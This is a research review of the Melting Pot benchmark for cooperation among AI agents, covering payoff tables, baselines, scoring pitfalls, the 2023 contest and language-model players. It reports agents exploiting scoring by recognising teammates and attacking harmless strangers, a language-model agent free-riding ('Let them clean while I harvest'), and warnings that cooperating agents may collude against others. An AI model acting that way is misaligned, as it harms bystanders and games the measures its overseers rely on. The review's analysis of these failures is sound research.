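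For behaviour that depends on what others do, the designers built bots called puppets. A puppet's neural network receives a goal as an extra input, such as "clean" or "eat". During training the goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns a reward for following the current one. In the test, a short script sets the goal according to what has just happened in the game. Turn-taking bots in Clean Up follow a timetable, cleaning for a couple of hundred steps and then eating for as long. In one scenario they start by eating, so a focal agent that permanently stops cooperating once someone defects would stop before the bots first cleaned the river.

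Agapiou and colleagues, who enlarged the suite in 2022, scripted several reciprocators for the Coin Game. The generous one takes only its own coins until its partner has taken three of the wrong colour within 150 steps, and then takes every coin for the next 150. The harsh one retaliates for 100 steps after a single theft. Two stronger versions begin their retaliation by favouring the partner's coins over their own, which also reduces their own reward. The best response to any of these four is to cooperate. Other scenarios pair the focal agent with a bot that always cooperates or always defects, and there the agent earns more by defecting. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

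Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, these bots don't need to simulate the game, because their script gets a signal whenever someone takes the wrong coin.

In Clean Up, "suspicious" reciprocators clean only while at least three other players are cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues describe a scenario in which two focal agents join five of these bots and must first get them to clean. Once all five have started, each sees four others cleaning, so they continue even if the focal agents leave for the orchard. Taken literally, however, the rule makes it impossible for the focal agents to get them started, since two cleaners are one short of the threshold.

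Bots can test for an ability that no agent has. In one version of Harvest, each walled orchard has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents, each trusting the other to guard one entrance and not strip the trees. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier trials that learning agents rarely managed this, so they trained bots to be trustworthy partners by penalising them for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Such a bot guards the entrance on its side and picks only the apples there. An agent that understood trust could rely on this bot, even though the bot itself has learned nothing about trust.

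Game theorists would recognize the strangers' strategies. In the second edition, the ten scenarios for the two-player prisoner's dilemma include unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit-for-tat with and without random errors, and grim reciprocators that defect permanently after their partner's first or second defection. Other bots exploit their partner until it punishes them, then switch to tit-for-tat. Apart from being played on a map, most of these strategies would have fit into Axelrod's tournaments.

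### A payoff table inside the world

Those ten scenarios belong to a family of substrates called "in the Matrix", which put a matrix game on a map. In the 2021 prisoner's dilemma, eight players collect green "cooperate" tokens and red "defect" tokens. A player can see its own stock of tokens but not anyone else's, although it can watch what others pick up. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, both receive rewards that depend on their stocks.

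The probability that a player makes each move equals that move's share of the tokens the player holds, and the reward is the expected payoff under these probabilities. The payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Suppose player A holds three cooperate tokens and one defect token, and player B holds one cooperate token and three defect tokens. A then cooperates with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

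| A's move | B's move | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 | 1 | 1 |

A's reward is (9 + 0 + 4 + 3)/16 = 1, and B's is (9 + 36 + 0 + 3)/16 = 3.

With these payoffs, a player earns 1 + 3q − p, where p is the player's share of cooperate tokens and q is the partner's. Switching from all defect tokens to all cooperate tokens lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner holds. The original dilemma therefore holds for every mixture of tokens.

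Unlike in the two-by-two game, cooperation on the map takes time and comes in degrees, and a player can see a partner's intentions forming and change its own plans or approach someone else. But the designers still decide what counts as cooperating, and they mark it in green. In Gathering, the payoff table came from experiments with trained agents, whereas here the designers wrote the table first and built the map around it.

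Rules outside the payoff table can still affect how much a player loses in an encounter. The 2021 rules made meeting a defector worse for a cooperator than S = 0 suggests. The player with the smaller reward left the map for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps and lost its tokens, while the other stayed and kept its own. In the worked encounter, A would lose a fifth of the episode in addition to scoring two points less than B, and B could go straight on to the next player with a stock that is still three-quarters red.

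Agapiou and colleagues changed this so that both players leave for the same length of time, 50 steps in the eight-player games and 5 in the two-player ones. Both return with one token of each kind, so no player can make a pure choice. A player who collects five cooperate tokens holds six out of seven and cooperates with a probability of 86 per cent. Agapiou and colleagues also raised T from 4 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the stocks in the example would now yield 1.06 and 3.56.

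### What the first agents could do

The 2021 suite had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning methods: A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose, and OPRE, which was designed for games with several players. For each method and substrate, they trained one group of agents, each for a billion steps. They also trained prosocial versions, which learned from the group's average reward, in every game except those where that average is always zero.

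The raw returns for the prisoner's dilemma on a map show how misleading a training score can be. For comparison, the last column gives the returns of an "exploiter", a selfish A3C agent that Leibo and colleagues trained directly on the test scenario.

| Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With training partners | 7.1 | 20.0 | – |
| Copies of one agent | 7.1 | 19.1 | – |
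| Six residents, two cooperating bots | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Six residents, two defecting bots | 7.4 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| One visitor, seven cooperating bots | 30.9 | 5.7 | 55.7 |
| One visitor, seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 | 60.8 |
| One visitor, seven bots that retaliate after one | 32.9 | 9.1 | 36.8 |

When each type played with its own kind, prosocial agents earned nearly three times as much as selfish ones, close to the ratio of R to P. As visitors, prosocial agents earned between a sixth and a little over a quarter as much.

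Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky. They attribute it to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them. Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial visitor to seven cooperators also did badly. In Stag Hunt, prosocial OPRE agents scored 41.6 in training but 16.4 when visiting bots that mostly hunted stag, while selfish ones scored 34.1.

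The scoring probably accounts for part of the drop. With one focal agent in the game, the per-capita return is that agent's own reward, which selfish agents learn to increase. A prosocial agent in a group of eight has learned to value an encounter between two others as much as one of its own, so it has little reason to hurry. Tokens may also run short. Agapiou and colleagues observe that a visitor has trouble finding cooperate tokens when seven bots are all gathering them. The table's payoffs of 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating would not lead one to expect returns as far apart as 30.9 and 5.7.

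The bots that retaliate were meant to reward cooperation. Leibo and colleagues expected the best visitor to cooperate until shortly before the end, but selfish agents that had learned to defect did almost as well as the exploiter. By a rough count, a visitor that defects twice against each of seven bots can collect 4 points fourteen times, or 56 in all, before all of them retaliate. If each bot tolerates no defection, the figure is 28. The actual returns of 52.3 and 32.9 are not far from these. With seven partners to exploit in a 1,000-step episode, a defector may not lose much to retaliation before the episode ends.

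Across the suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. The exception was Clean Up, where Leibo and colleagues reported that only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. All three kinds of selfish agent earned 0.0 in training, while the prosocial groups earned 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6 per agent. With three free-riding bots present, the prosocial returns fell to between 3.5 and 28.4, and the selfish ones stayed at zero. Selfish agents could do well if others cleaned. Among four altruistic bots, selfish OPRE agents averaged 330.6 and prosocial ones 290.7.

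In the open version of Harvest, selfish agents earned about 16 apples each in training, while agents moving at random earned 30. Prosocial groups earned between 51 and 66. Perolat and colleagues also saw selfish agents do worse than random ones in their experiments.

The bots themselves usually earned more with prosocial agents, except in games such as cooking, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task.

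Agapiou and colleagues more than doubled the suite, to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. They repeated the comparison with three training runs for each substrate. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up and several other dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and open Harvest. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well across the suite, an agent would have to switch between self-interest and concern for the group depending on the situation.

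Of the learning methods tested, V-MPO ranked first and A3C last in the original edition of Melting Pot, but in the 2022 edition A3C, renamed ACB, ranked first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a component that rescales the learning signal so that one set of training parameters suits games with very different rewards. Only V-MPO used PopArt in the original edition, and A3C had gained it by 2022. One method can therefore outscore another on Melting Pot for technical reasons, without producing more sociable agents.

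### Scores that looked better than the play

A return of 30 is excellent in some scenarios and dismal in others, so the published comparisons convert returns to a common scale:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent acting at random was expected to earn the lowest return and the exploiter the highest, and often they did. But the exploiter learns selfishly and from scratch among fixed bots, and it fails in some scenarios. Strong opponents can beat it before it learns anything, whereas agents that train together start out equally weak and improve at a similar pace. In Clean Up and open Harvest, the exploiter's selfishness lowers its own return.

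In Clean Up with three free riders, for example, the exploiter earned nothing. The best of the other agents earned 28.4 and so received a score of 1, although the same agents had earned 188.6 in training. An agent that earned 18.7 received a score of 0.66.

Agapiou and colleagues list the scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play, and warn that the other agents' scores in them look artificially high. The list includes this Clean Up scenario, one in Harvest, three in a team game about holding a hill, and five in a version of rock-paper-scissors. For the rock-paper-scissors scenarios, they used OPRE to train a replacement exploiter, and it did well.

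In the Coin Game, the problem was at the other end of the scale, set by the random agent. Pairs of defectors usually end up near zero, but the random agent's return was a large negative number. With invented figures, if the random agent gets −90 and the best agent gets 10, a pair of defectors that gets 0 scores 90/100 = 0.9. All the trained agents appeared to do well, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

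In some cooking scenarios, where players prepare dishes together, the random agent beat every trained one. Competent bots did the cooking, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents obstructed them. Most earlier work on the game gives agents small bonuses in training for intermediate steps, but Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat all substrates alike. The trained agents' low scores therefore reflect how hard it is to discover a whole recipe by chance, as well as any trouble with teamwork.

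Agapiou and colleagues present their numbers as a rough indication of what standard methods can do without careful tuning, and they urge other researchers to run their own baselines. The raw returns and the agents' observed behaviour are more reliable than the scaled scores.

### Results since 2022

Opponent shaping has produced one of the clearest improvements on the original baselines. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Juan Duque and colleagues, introduces an opponent-shaping method and tests it on the two scenarios for open Harvest. In both, five copies of the agent share six apple patches with two bots that overharvest. The bots attack readily in one scenario and never in the other.

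The agent scored 1.78 and 1.48 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploiter is meant to score 1. Its average was 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the next best agent. In recorded episodes, the agent's groups kept more patches alive for longer than groups trained with PPO, whether or not the PPO agents shared their rewards. The method, designed to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, still worked when two of the seven players were strangers that tried to strip the trees.

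The size of the lead is harder to judge. The figures are for the best of ten training runs, following the practice of a 2023 contest on the suite, so they are a poor guide to a typical run. An exploiter is also easy to beat in open Harvest, since it overharvests like other selfish learners. It averages 0.83 in the same comparison, although its score should be 1 by definition. The results also cover only two scenarios in one substrate, both with the focal agents in the majority, so they do not show how the agent would do as a visitor.

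Much work that uses Melting Pot doesn't test agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains agents that build a predictive model of their world and communicate with one another. It uses four of the suite's games, replaces individual rewards with the group's total, and omits the test scenarios because it studies cooperative performance rather than performance with new partners. This is a legitimate use of the games, but it produces only training scores, which Melting Pot was meant to supplement with tests alongside unfamiliar agents.

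Scaled scores also need careful interpretation. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports 100 per cent for its best method in Clean Up, a cooking game and repeated Bach or Stravinsky, against an average of 89.8 per cent for MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. In each game the best method scores exactly 100 and the worst exactly 0, as would happen if scores were scaled between the best and worst of the methods compared. The 100 per cent therefore probably does not mean that the agents have mastered Clean Up.

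Other researchers have returned to the problem of unfamiliar partners. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) presents PIP, a method that predicts what a partner intends when the agent can see only part of the map. PIP had the highest average performance across two cooking games and a Melting Pot substrate, and was also evaluated with human partners. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent in 30 scenarios across four Melting Pot environments, without telling it what strategies the bots might follow.

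All these agents could practise in the game before the test. But a hospital or a road authority may have years of records and no freedom to experiment on the people they describe. *Molten Pot*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses such cases by testing offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings of earlier play. It covers five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios, with about a terabyte of recorded episodes.

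Recordings are a poor way to learn about reciprocity. An agent that plays the game can take a coin of the wrong colour and find out whether its partner retaliates, but an offline learner sees retaliation only if a recorded player provoked it. The offline learner also has to work out which kind of partner each recording shows, since taking a coin may go unpunished in one episode and start prolonged mutual retaliation in another.

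Molten Pot has three settings of increasing difficulty:

1. The agent learns from recordings of a single scenario and plays in that scenario, with the same background population.
2. It learns from the recordings of all of a substrate's scenarios together. Nothing marks which partners it is facing, so it has to adapt to them as it plays.
3. It learns from some scenarios and plays in others, which differ from them in one particular social respect.

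Only the third setting keeps to Melting Pot's rule that test partners must be strangers, because in the first two the agent has already watched them. Researchers can also use it to locate a failure more precisely than with the original suite, because the designers change one thing at a time. *Benchmarking Offline RL in Mixed-Motive Social Settings* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a talk on the work by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, lists the players' roles and the threshold at which a reciprocator retaliates among the changes. For example, an agent might learn from bots that forgive two thefts and then meet one that forgives none.

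The benchmark's designers tried four standard offline methods. Some reached high returns but often failed once the social dynamics changed. Formanek calls this a "social robustness gap".

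## What a high Melting Pot score measures

Melting Pot's main score, the focal per-capita return, counts only the rewards of the agents under test. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and MIT used it to rank entries in a contest on cooperation. The organisers wrote in the foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, that agents would have to cooperate to earn a high return in the games they had chosen, but the results cast doubt on this.

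### The contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' account of the event and its results. Each team had to submit agents for four substrates: the eight-player prisoner's dilemma on a map, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and the nine-player Territory: Rooms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024) explains the rules of Territory: Rooms. Players claim walls by touching them or firing a claiming beam, and the walls they hold give rewards at random times. A second beam destroys walls and can permanently remove a player from the game, which frees that player's walls for others to claim.

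Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and 73 teams submitted agents at this stage. In a later ten-day practice phase, teams also received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios, but had no access to the bots' code. Then 23 teams selected entries, and the organisers ran these on all 51 held-out scenarios.

According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scores in each scenario were scaled so that the worst published baseline got 0 and the best got 1. A team's final score was the average of its average scores in the four substrates. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

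Scores had no upper limit, so a very high score in one substrate could make up for low scores in three others. For example, an entry that scored 3 in one substrate and 0.4 in each of the other three would average 1.05 and beat an entry that matched the best baseline everywhere. Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams ranked highly because of a few substrates and performed very badly in others.

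The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many partners. They took social welfare to be the sum of all players' rewards, including strangers' rewards, but did not use this sum in the ranking. Instead, they chose scenarios in which an agent could do well while raising welfare, although it could also do well at the strangers' expense.

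### A winner that recognised its teammates

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each substrate instead of submitting trained agents. The programs used breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route on a grid, to reach goals around obstacles. The team could watch how its programs did in the scenarios and adjust them. Trivedi and colleagues think this approach worked well because the rules of these games are fairly easy for people to understand.

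In Territory: Rooms, every copy of the program began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger. Agents that met later greeted each other with the same beam. They also treated any player that fired it more than eight times as a stranger, because there were only eight others to greet. They attacked strangers within reach and retreated while they waited to fire again.

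In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became permanent harvesters. One cleaner would leave for the orchard if it saw at least two other players in the water, and the other would leave if it saw at least three. This solved a real cooperation problem, because the agents divided the work during the episode, as Leibo and colleagues had wanted.

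The prisoner's dilemma program did not distinguish between teammates and strangers. Its agents picked up red "defect" tokens whenever they could see any, and looked for an encounter once they had two tokens of the same colour. Of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues profiled, the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma.

A teammate's reward counted towards the score as much as an agent's own, and a stranger's did not count, so every team had a reason to make its agents tell teammates from strangers. Qin and colleagues, whose trained agents came second, had them colour the walls of Territory: Rooms in a pattern that teammates would recognise. In the prisoner's dilemma, they wanted their agents to cooperate with one another but either cooperate weakly with strangers or defect against them. Another team considered this strategy ideal but found the players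 too hard to tell apart from the images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

### What happened to the strangers

Trivedi and colleagues examined the behaviour of the top 12 entries and compared the returns of the focal and background agents. Entries with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, and the problem was worst with hand-written programs. In one case in Territory: Rooms, two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

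A low background return does not always mean that the focal agents behaved badly, since some bots are free riders, unconditional defectors or aggressors. For example, an agent that defends its room against an aggressor lowers the background return. But the winning program attacked strangers whether or not they had been hostile, and in two of the four public scenarios for this game the bots did nothing.

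In the organisers' other, milder example, from Clean Up, focal agents lined up to recognise each other, started cleaning to trigger bots that clean when others do, and then switched to eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial. A scenario that Agapiou and colleagues designed in 2022 rewards much the same behaviour.

The ranking was statistically sound, and a rerun would probably have produced the same winner. The top teams' 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped very little, and the order held when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the scores moved closer together.

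Trivedi and colleagues admit they had expected trained agents not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not accounted for hand-written programs. They think ranking teams separately on each substrate would have prevented a team from winning on the basis of a few games, and that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than a single score did. They also suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

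### Estimating the abilities behind a score

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results with a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers a system's abilities from its scores on tasks with known demands. The organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, each of the 51 scenarios made. Some demands, such as partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, applied to exactly the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues kept one demand from each set of duplicates and dropped any that was not associated with lower scores. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and being a visitor.

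The model assigns each entry an ability for each of the seven demands and a single base rate, all between 0 and 1. It predicts the entry's score in a scenario by multiplying together one number for each demand. That number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes the demand and the base rate if it does not. The entry's profile is the set of abilities and base rate that best fits its actual scores, after those scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

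Two entries show how this works:

| Entry | Base rate | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 (the winner) | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.806⁷ = 0.22 | 0.806⁶ × 0.834 = 0.23 |

The winner is ahead when a scenario has no demands but falls behind when it requires reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues describe the base rate as the chance of success with no demand present, but in their formula that chance is the base rate raised to the seventh power. Small differences between base rates therefore matter more than they seem to.

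Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, but they were not consistently more cooperative. The winner's estimated ability as a visitor was 0.97, far above that of most other entries. Some lower-scoring entries were clearly better at reciprocity and following conventions, and some were better with prosocial newcomers. Entries differed little in teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading entries, including some trained ones, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little extra reward.

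The labels limit how much can be concluded from this finding. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so estimates of the corresponding abilities are uncertain. For several entries the labels predicted scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues compared abilities only where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation. They also did not account for differences between substrates. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still require cooperation, because six other labels were dropped from the analysis.

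The link between high scores and high base rates is also partly built into the method. When labels are sparse, most of the factors in most of the products are base rates, so an entry can hardly do well on average without a high one. An ability depends on how far an entry's score falls when the demand is present. An entry that scored 0.14 everywhere would therefore get a reciprocity of about 0.76, against the winner's 0.42, even though both would earn the same where reciprocity was required. This objection does not undermine Team 4's lead, because its predicted score in such a scenario is higher in absolute terms. However, reciprocity is estimated from focal returns, which cannot confirm that an agent actually returned a favour.

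### Was the scoring, the suite or the idea of a single score at fault?

There is strong evidence that the organisers scored the contest badly. They included the welfare of strangers in their definition of cooperative intelligence but left it out of the ranking, and the winning program attacked strangers on sight. Agapiou and colleagues had ruled out the total reward of all players as the main score for Melting Pot as a whole because it is always zero in purely competitive games. None of the contest's four games is purely competitive, so the organisers could have used the total.

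Melting Pot may still be able to measure cooperation. Leibo and colleagues had already suggested reporting the background agents' returns, which may indicate how trained agents would affect people. The organisers detected the harm in their contest by comparing these returns. But the returns can miss some harm. A bot that does nothing in Territory: Rooms presumably earns nothing whether the focal agents leave it alone or remove it. To detect the removal, a tester would need something like the peace measure of Perolat and colleagues, which counts the agents still on the map.

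Whether any single score could capture cooperation is harder to settle. The contest's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma were R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. For one encounter between a focal agent and a stranger who both make pure choices, three possible scores are:

| Stranger | Focal agent | Focal reward | Total reward | Smaller reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 | 3 |
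| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In this game, defecting against everyone maximises focal reward, while cooperating with everyone, including a stranger who always defects, maximises total reward. Doing what the stranger does maximises the smaller of the two players' rewards, so a single measure can identify reciprocity here. In most of the simple games that Cobben and colleagues used, the choice of measure hardly mattered, so they report only total welfare in their main results.

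But a score that suits one game can fail in another. If one player in Territory: Rooms were an idle bot, the smallest reward would be zero however well the other players treated it and each other. Perolat and colleagues argued in 2017 that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed motives, and in their experiments the harvest recovered while peace declined. Hughes and colleagues took the same view in 2018, as did *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language models that share a resource.

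These results show that a single number leaves out part of what happened, but they don't rule out ranking entries sensibly with one. A tester can always combine several measures into one by deciding how many apples peace or equality is worth. The evidence suggests that every such score depends on a judgement about whose rewards count and how much, and that this judgement has to fit the game. The contest's score counted only teammates' rewards, and cooperation within a team can harm everyone else. *CoopEval* (2026) warns that language model agents that cooperate while disregarding others may be colluding and reducing overall welfare.

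In the successor contest, which used language models, Smith and colleagues scored entries by the share of all players, including strangers, who followed jointly cooperative strategies. The designers still decided which strategies to label cooperative, as they do in a payoff table.

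## Language models as players

Researchers train agents in Melting Pot from scratch on each game, sometimes for a billion steps. A language model has already been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and the tragedy of the commons before its first move. It can follow written rules, negotiate, keep notes, write programs and improve from one round to the next without changing its parameters. Experiments with language models are therefore easier to run but harder to interpret, because a model that cooperates may be repeating what people have written about the game.

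### Playing step by step

*Hypothetical Minds* put GPT-4 into Melting Pot in 2024. The prompts explained the rules and described the map in words, and a pathfinding routine carried out the model's plans. GPT-4 guessed its partner's strategy and tested each guess by predicting the partner's next choice. A guess has a value V, which changes after each prediction:

V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on a guess once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row (0.3, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76).

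The agent earned more than every rival method in five of the ten scenarios for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. With tit-for-tat partners, it forgave some defections, which avoided long runs of alternating retaliation. It defected against partners that exploit until punished, then cooperated once they began to cooperate. But OPRE, the reinforcement learning method from the original Melting Pot tests, earned the most overall. One likely reason is that GPT-4 often crossed the map for tokens when others were closer.

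GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, is a simulation without a map. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. Starting from a full lake, each copy can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and the next month starts with 80. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

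Across this game and two others with the same arithmetic, GPT-4o sustained the resource for 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, the best result among 15 models. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 per cent, and most models never succeeded. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

Agents did significantly better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the added sentence also states the largest sustainable catch. The improvement may therefore come as much from not having to calculate this limit as from moral reasoning.

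Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Some groups could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the laws that passed took effect.

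When fish were plentiful, groups lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 75 per cent of runs with laws and 52.5 per cent without. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed exiling a member but almost always voted the proposal down. In a separate test of one exile law, agents voted in favour 8 per cent of the time if a preview named the victim, and 55 per cent if the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

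### Hidden rules and unfamiliar teammates

In *OpenSocialJax*, published in October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested more recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. They had five agents play extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest without talking, and told each in its prompt that only its own score counted.

Some of the rules are hidden. In Cleanup, an agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two items in the right order. Seven of the sixteen possible ordered pairs each have a different effect, which gives 16!/9! = 57,657,600 possible sets of rules. The rules and the map stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, and agents carry their notes from one trial to the next.

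Almost every model earned more apples in the second trial of Cleanup than in the first, but several then earned fewer as the number of agents cleaning fell. Guo and colleagues track the number of agents cleaning with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. The value is 2 when two agents split the work equally, and about 1.5 when one agent does 80 per cent and the other four do 5 per cent each.

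The number fell for nearly every model. A sensible division of labour would also lower it, but teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did less cleaning in total and earned less. One GPT-6-Sol agent collected 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste. In its notes, it named the three agents that had done the cleaning and added, "Let them clean while I harvest."

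The Harvest prompt included the rule that a patch eaten bare never recovers, so ignorance of it cannot explain overharvesting. Every team ran out of apples before the end, as even a perfectly cooperative team would just before step 400, but most ran out early and earned little more than a simple program that always grabs the nearest food it can. A team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept its orchard going much longer and earned the most. After the second trial, even these agents became less patient because they expected the others to take any apples they left.

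Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples so the orchard could regrow, writing in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others." The orchard was gone as quickly as in the other models' own teams.

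In one game, a single agent can clean enough of the river for apples to grow, but in the other, an agent that leaves apples unpicked cannot stop the other four from eating them. Each comparison used only three random configurations, so small differences between models mean little.

### Social situations in words

Concordia, a DeepMind library for simulating social life, replaces the grid with text. Language-model players describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, determines what happens. Players can therefore make promises, persuade and haggle, which the prisoner's dilemma does not allow.

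In the 2024 contest built on Concordia, agents could talk but still scored lower when they had to negotiate. Being able to talk therefore did not remove the bargaining problem that separately trained agents have in Bach or Stravinsky. The contest's results do not show how well the models of late 2026 negotiate.

### Writing the policy as a program

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, instead of choosing every move itself. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do this for ten-player versions of Gathering and Cleanup. The procedure is a loop:

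1. The model receives a description of the game and writes a policy in Python.
2. Automatic checks reject unsafe or broken code.
3. All ten agents run the program for 1,000 steps in each of five test games.
4. The model sees its code and the results, and revises the program. This happens three times.

Some models received only the average reward, while others also received the efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace measures that Perolat and colleagues introduced. The table gives efficiency, the group's total reward per step.

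| Method | Gathering | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward and group measures | 3.53 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward and group measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |

The extra measures helped most in Cleanup, where having too few cleaners can produce the same average reward as having too many. With too few, apple growth falls, which lowers sustainability. With too many, some agents give up reward to do unnecessary cleaning, which lowers equality. A model given both measures can use them to determine whether more or fewer cleaners are needed. However, with three runs per setting, Gemini's results with and without the measures overlapped.

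The programs' lead over Q-learning is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, because they had access to the entire map and to ready-made routines for finding paths and aiming. The Q-learner stored its estimates in a table built on features Gallego chose by hand.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, also from 2026, Gallego gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code of the whole procedure and let it change the prompts, the feedback, the helper routines and the number of revisions. In Cleanup, efficiency rose from 1.93 to about 3.2 when Gemini wrote the policies, and from 0.86 to about 3.1 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them.

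The goal that Gallego set affected what Claude Opus 4.6 added. When the goal was the reward of the worst-off agent, every run introduced an explicit way of sharing the cleaning, usually a rota. When the goal was total reward, none did. The rota gives each agent a slot:

slot = (agent's number + ⌊step/T⌋) mod n

If ten agents work in shifts of T = 100 steps and those in slots 0 to 2 clean, agents 0, 1 and 2 clean during the first shift and agents 9, 0 and 1 during the second. Under Gemini's fair programs, agents earned 316 points on average and the worst-off agent earned 290. Total reward was only 1 per cent lower than under the programs written to maximise it.

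### One program in every place

Gallego describes the cooperation in these experiments as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". The original payoff table shows the difference. If one author writes a single program for both players of the prisoner's dilemma, and the program cooperates with probability p, each player expects:

1 + 3p − p = 1 + 2p

The payoff is highest at p = 1. The author will choose cooperation because the program can never meet a partner that behaves differently, so neither the temptation payoff of 4 nor the sucker's payoff of 0 affects the choice. If two authors each write one player's program, they face the dilemma again.

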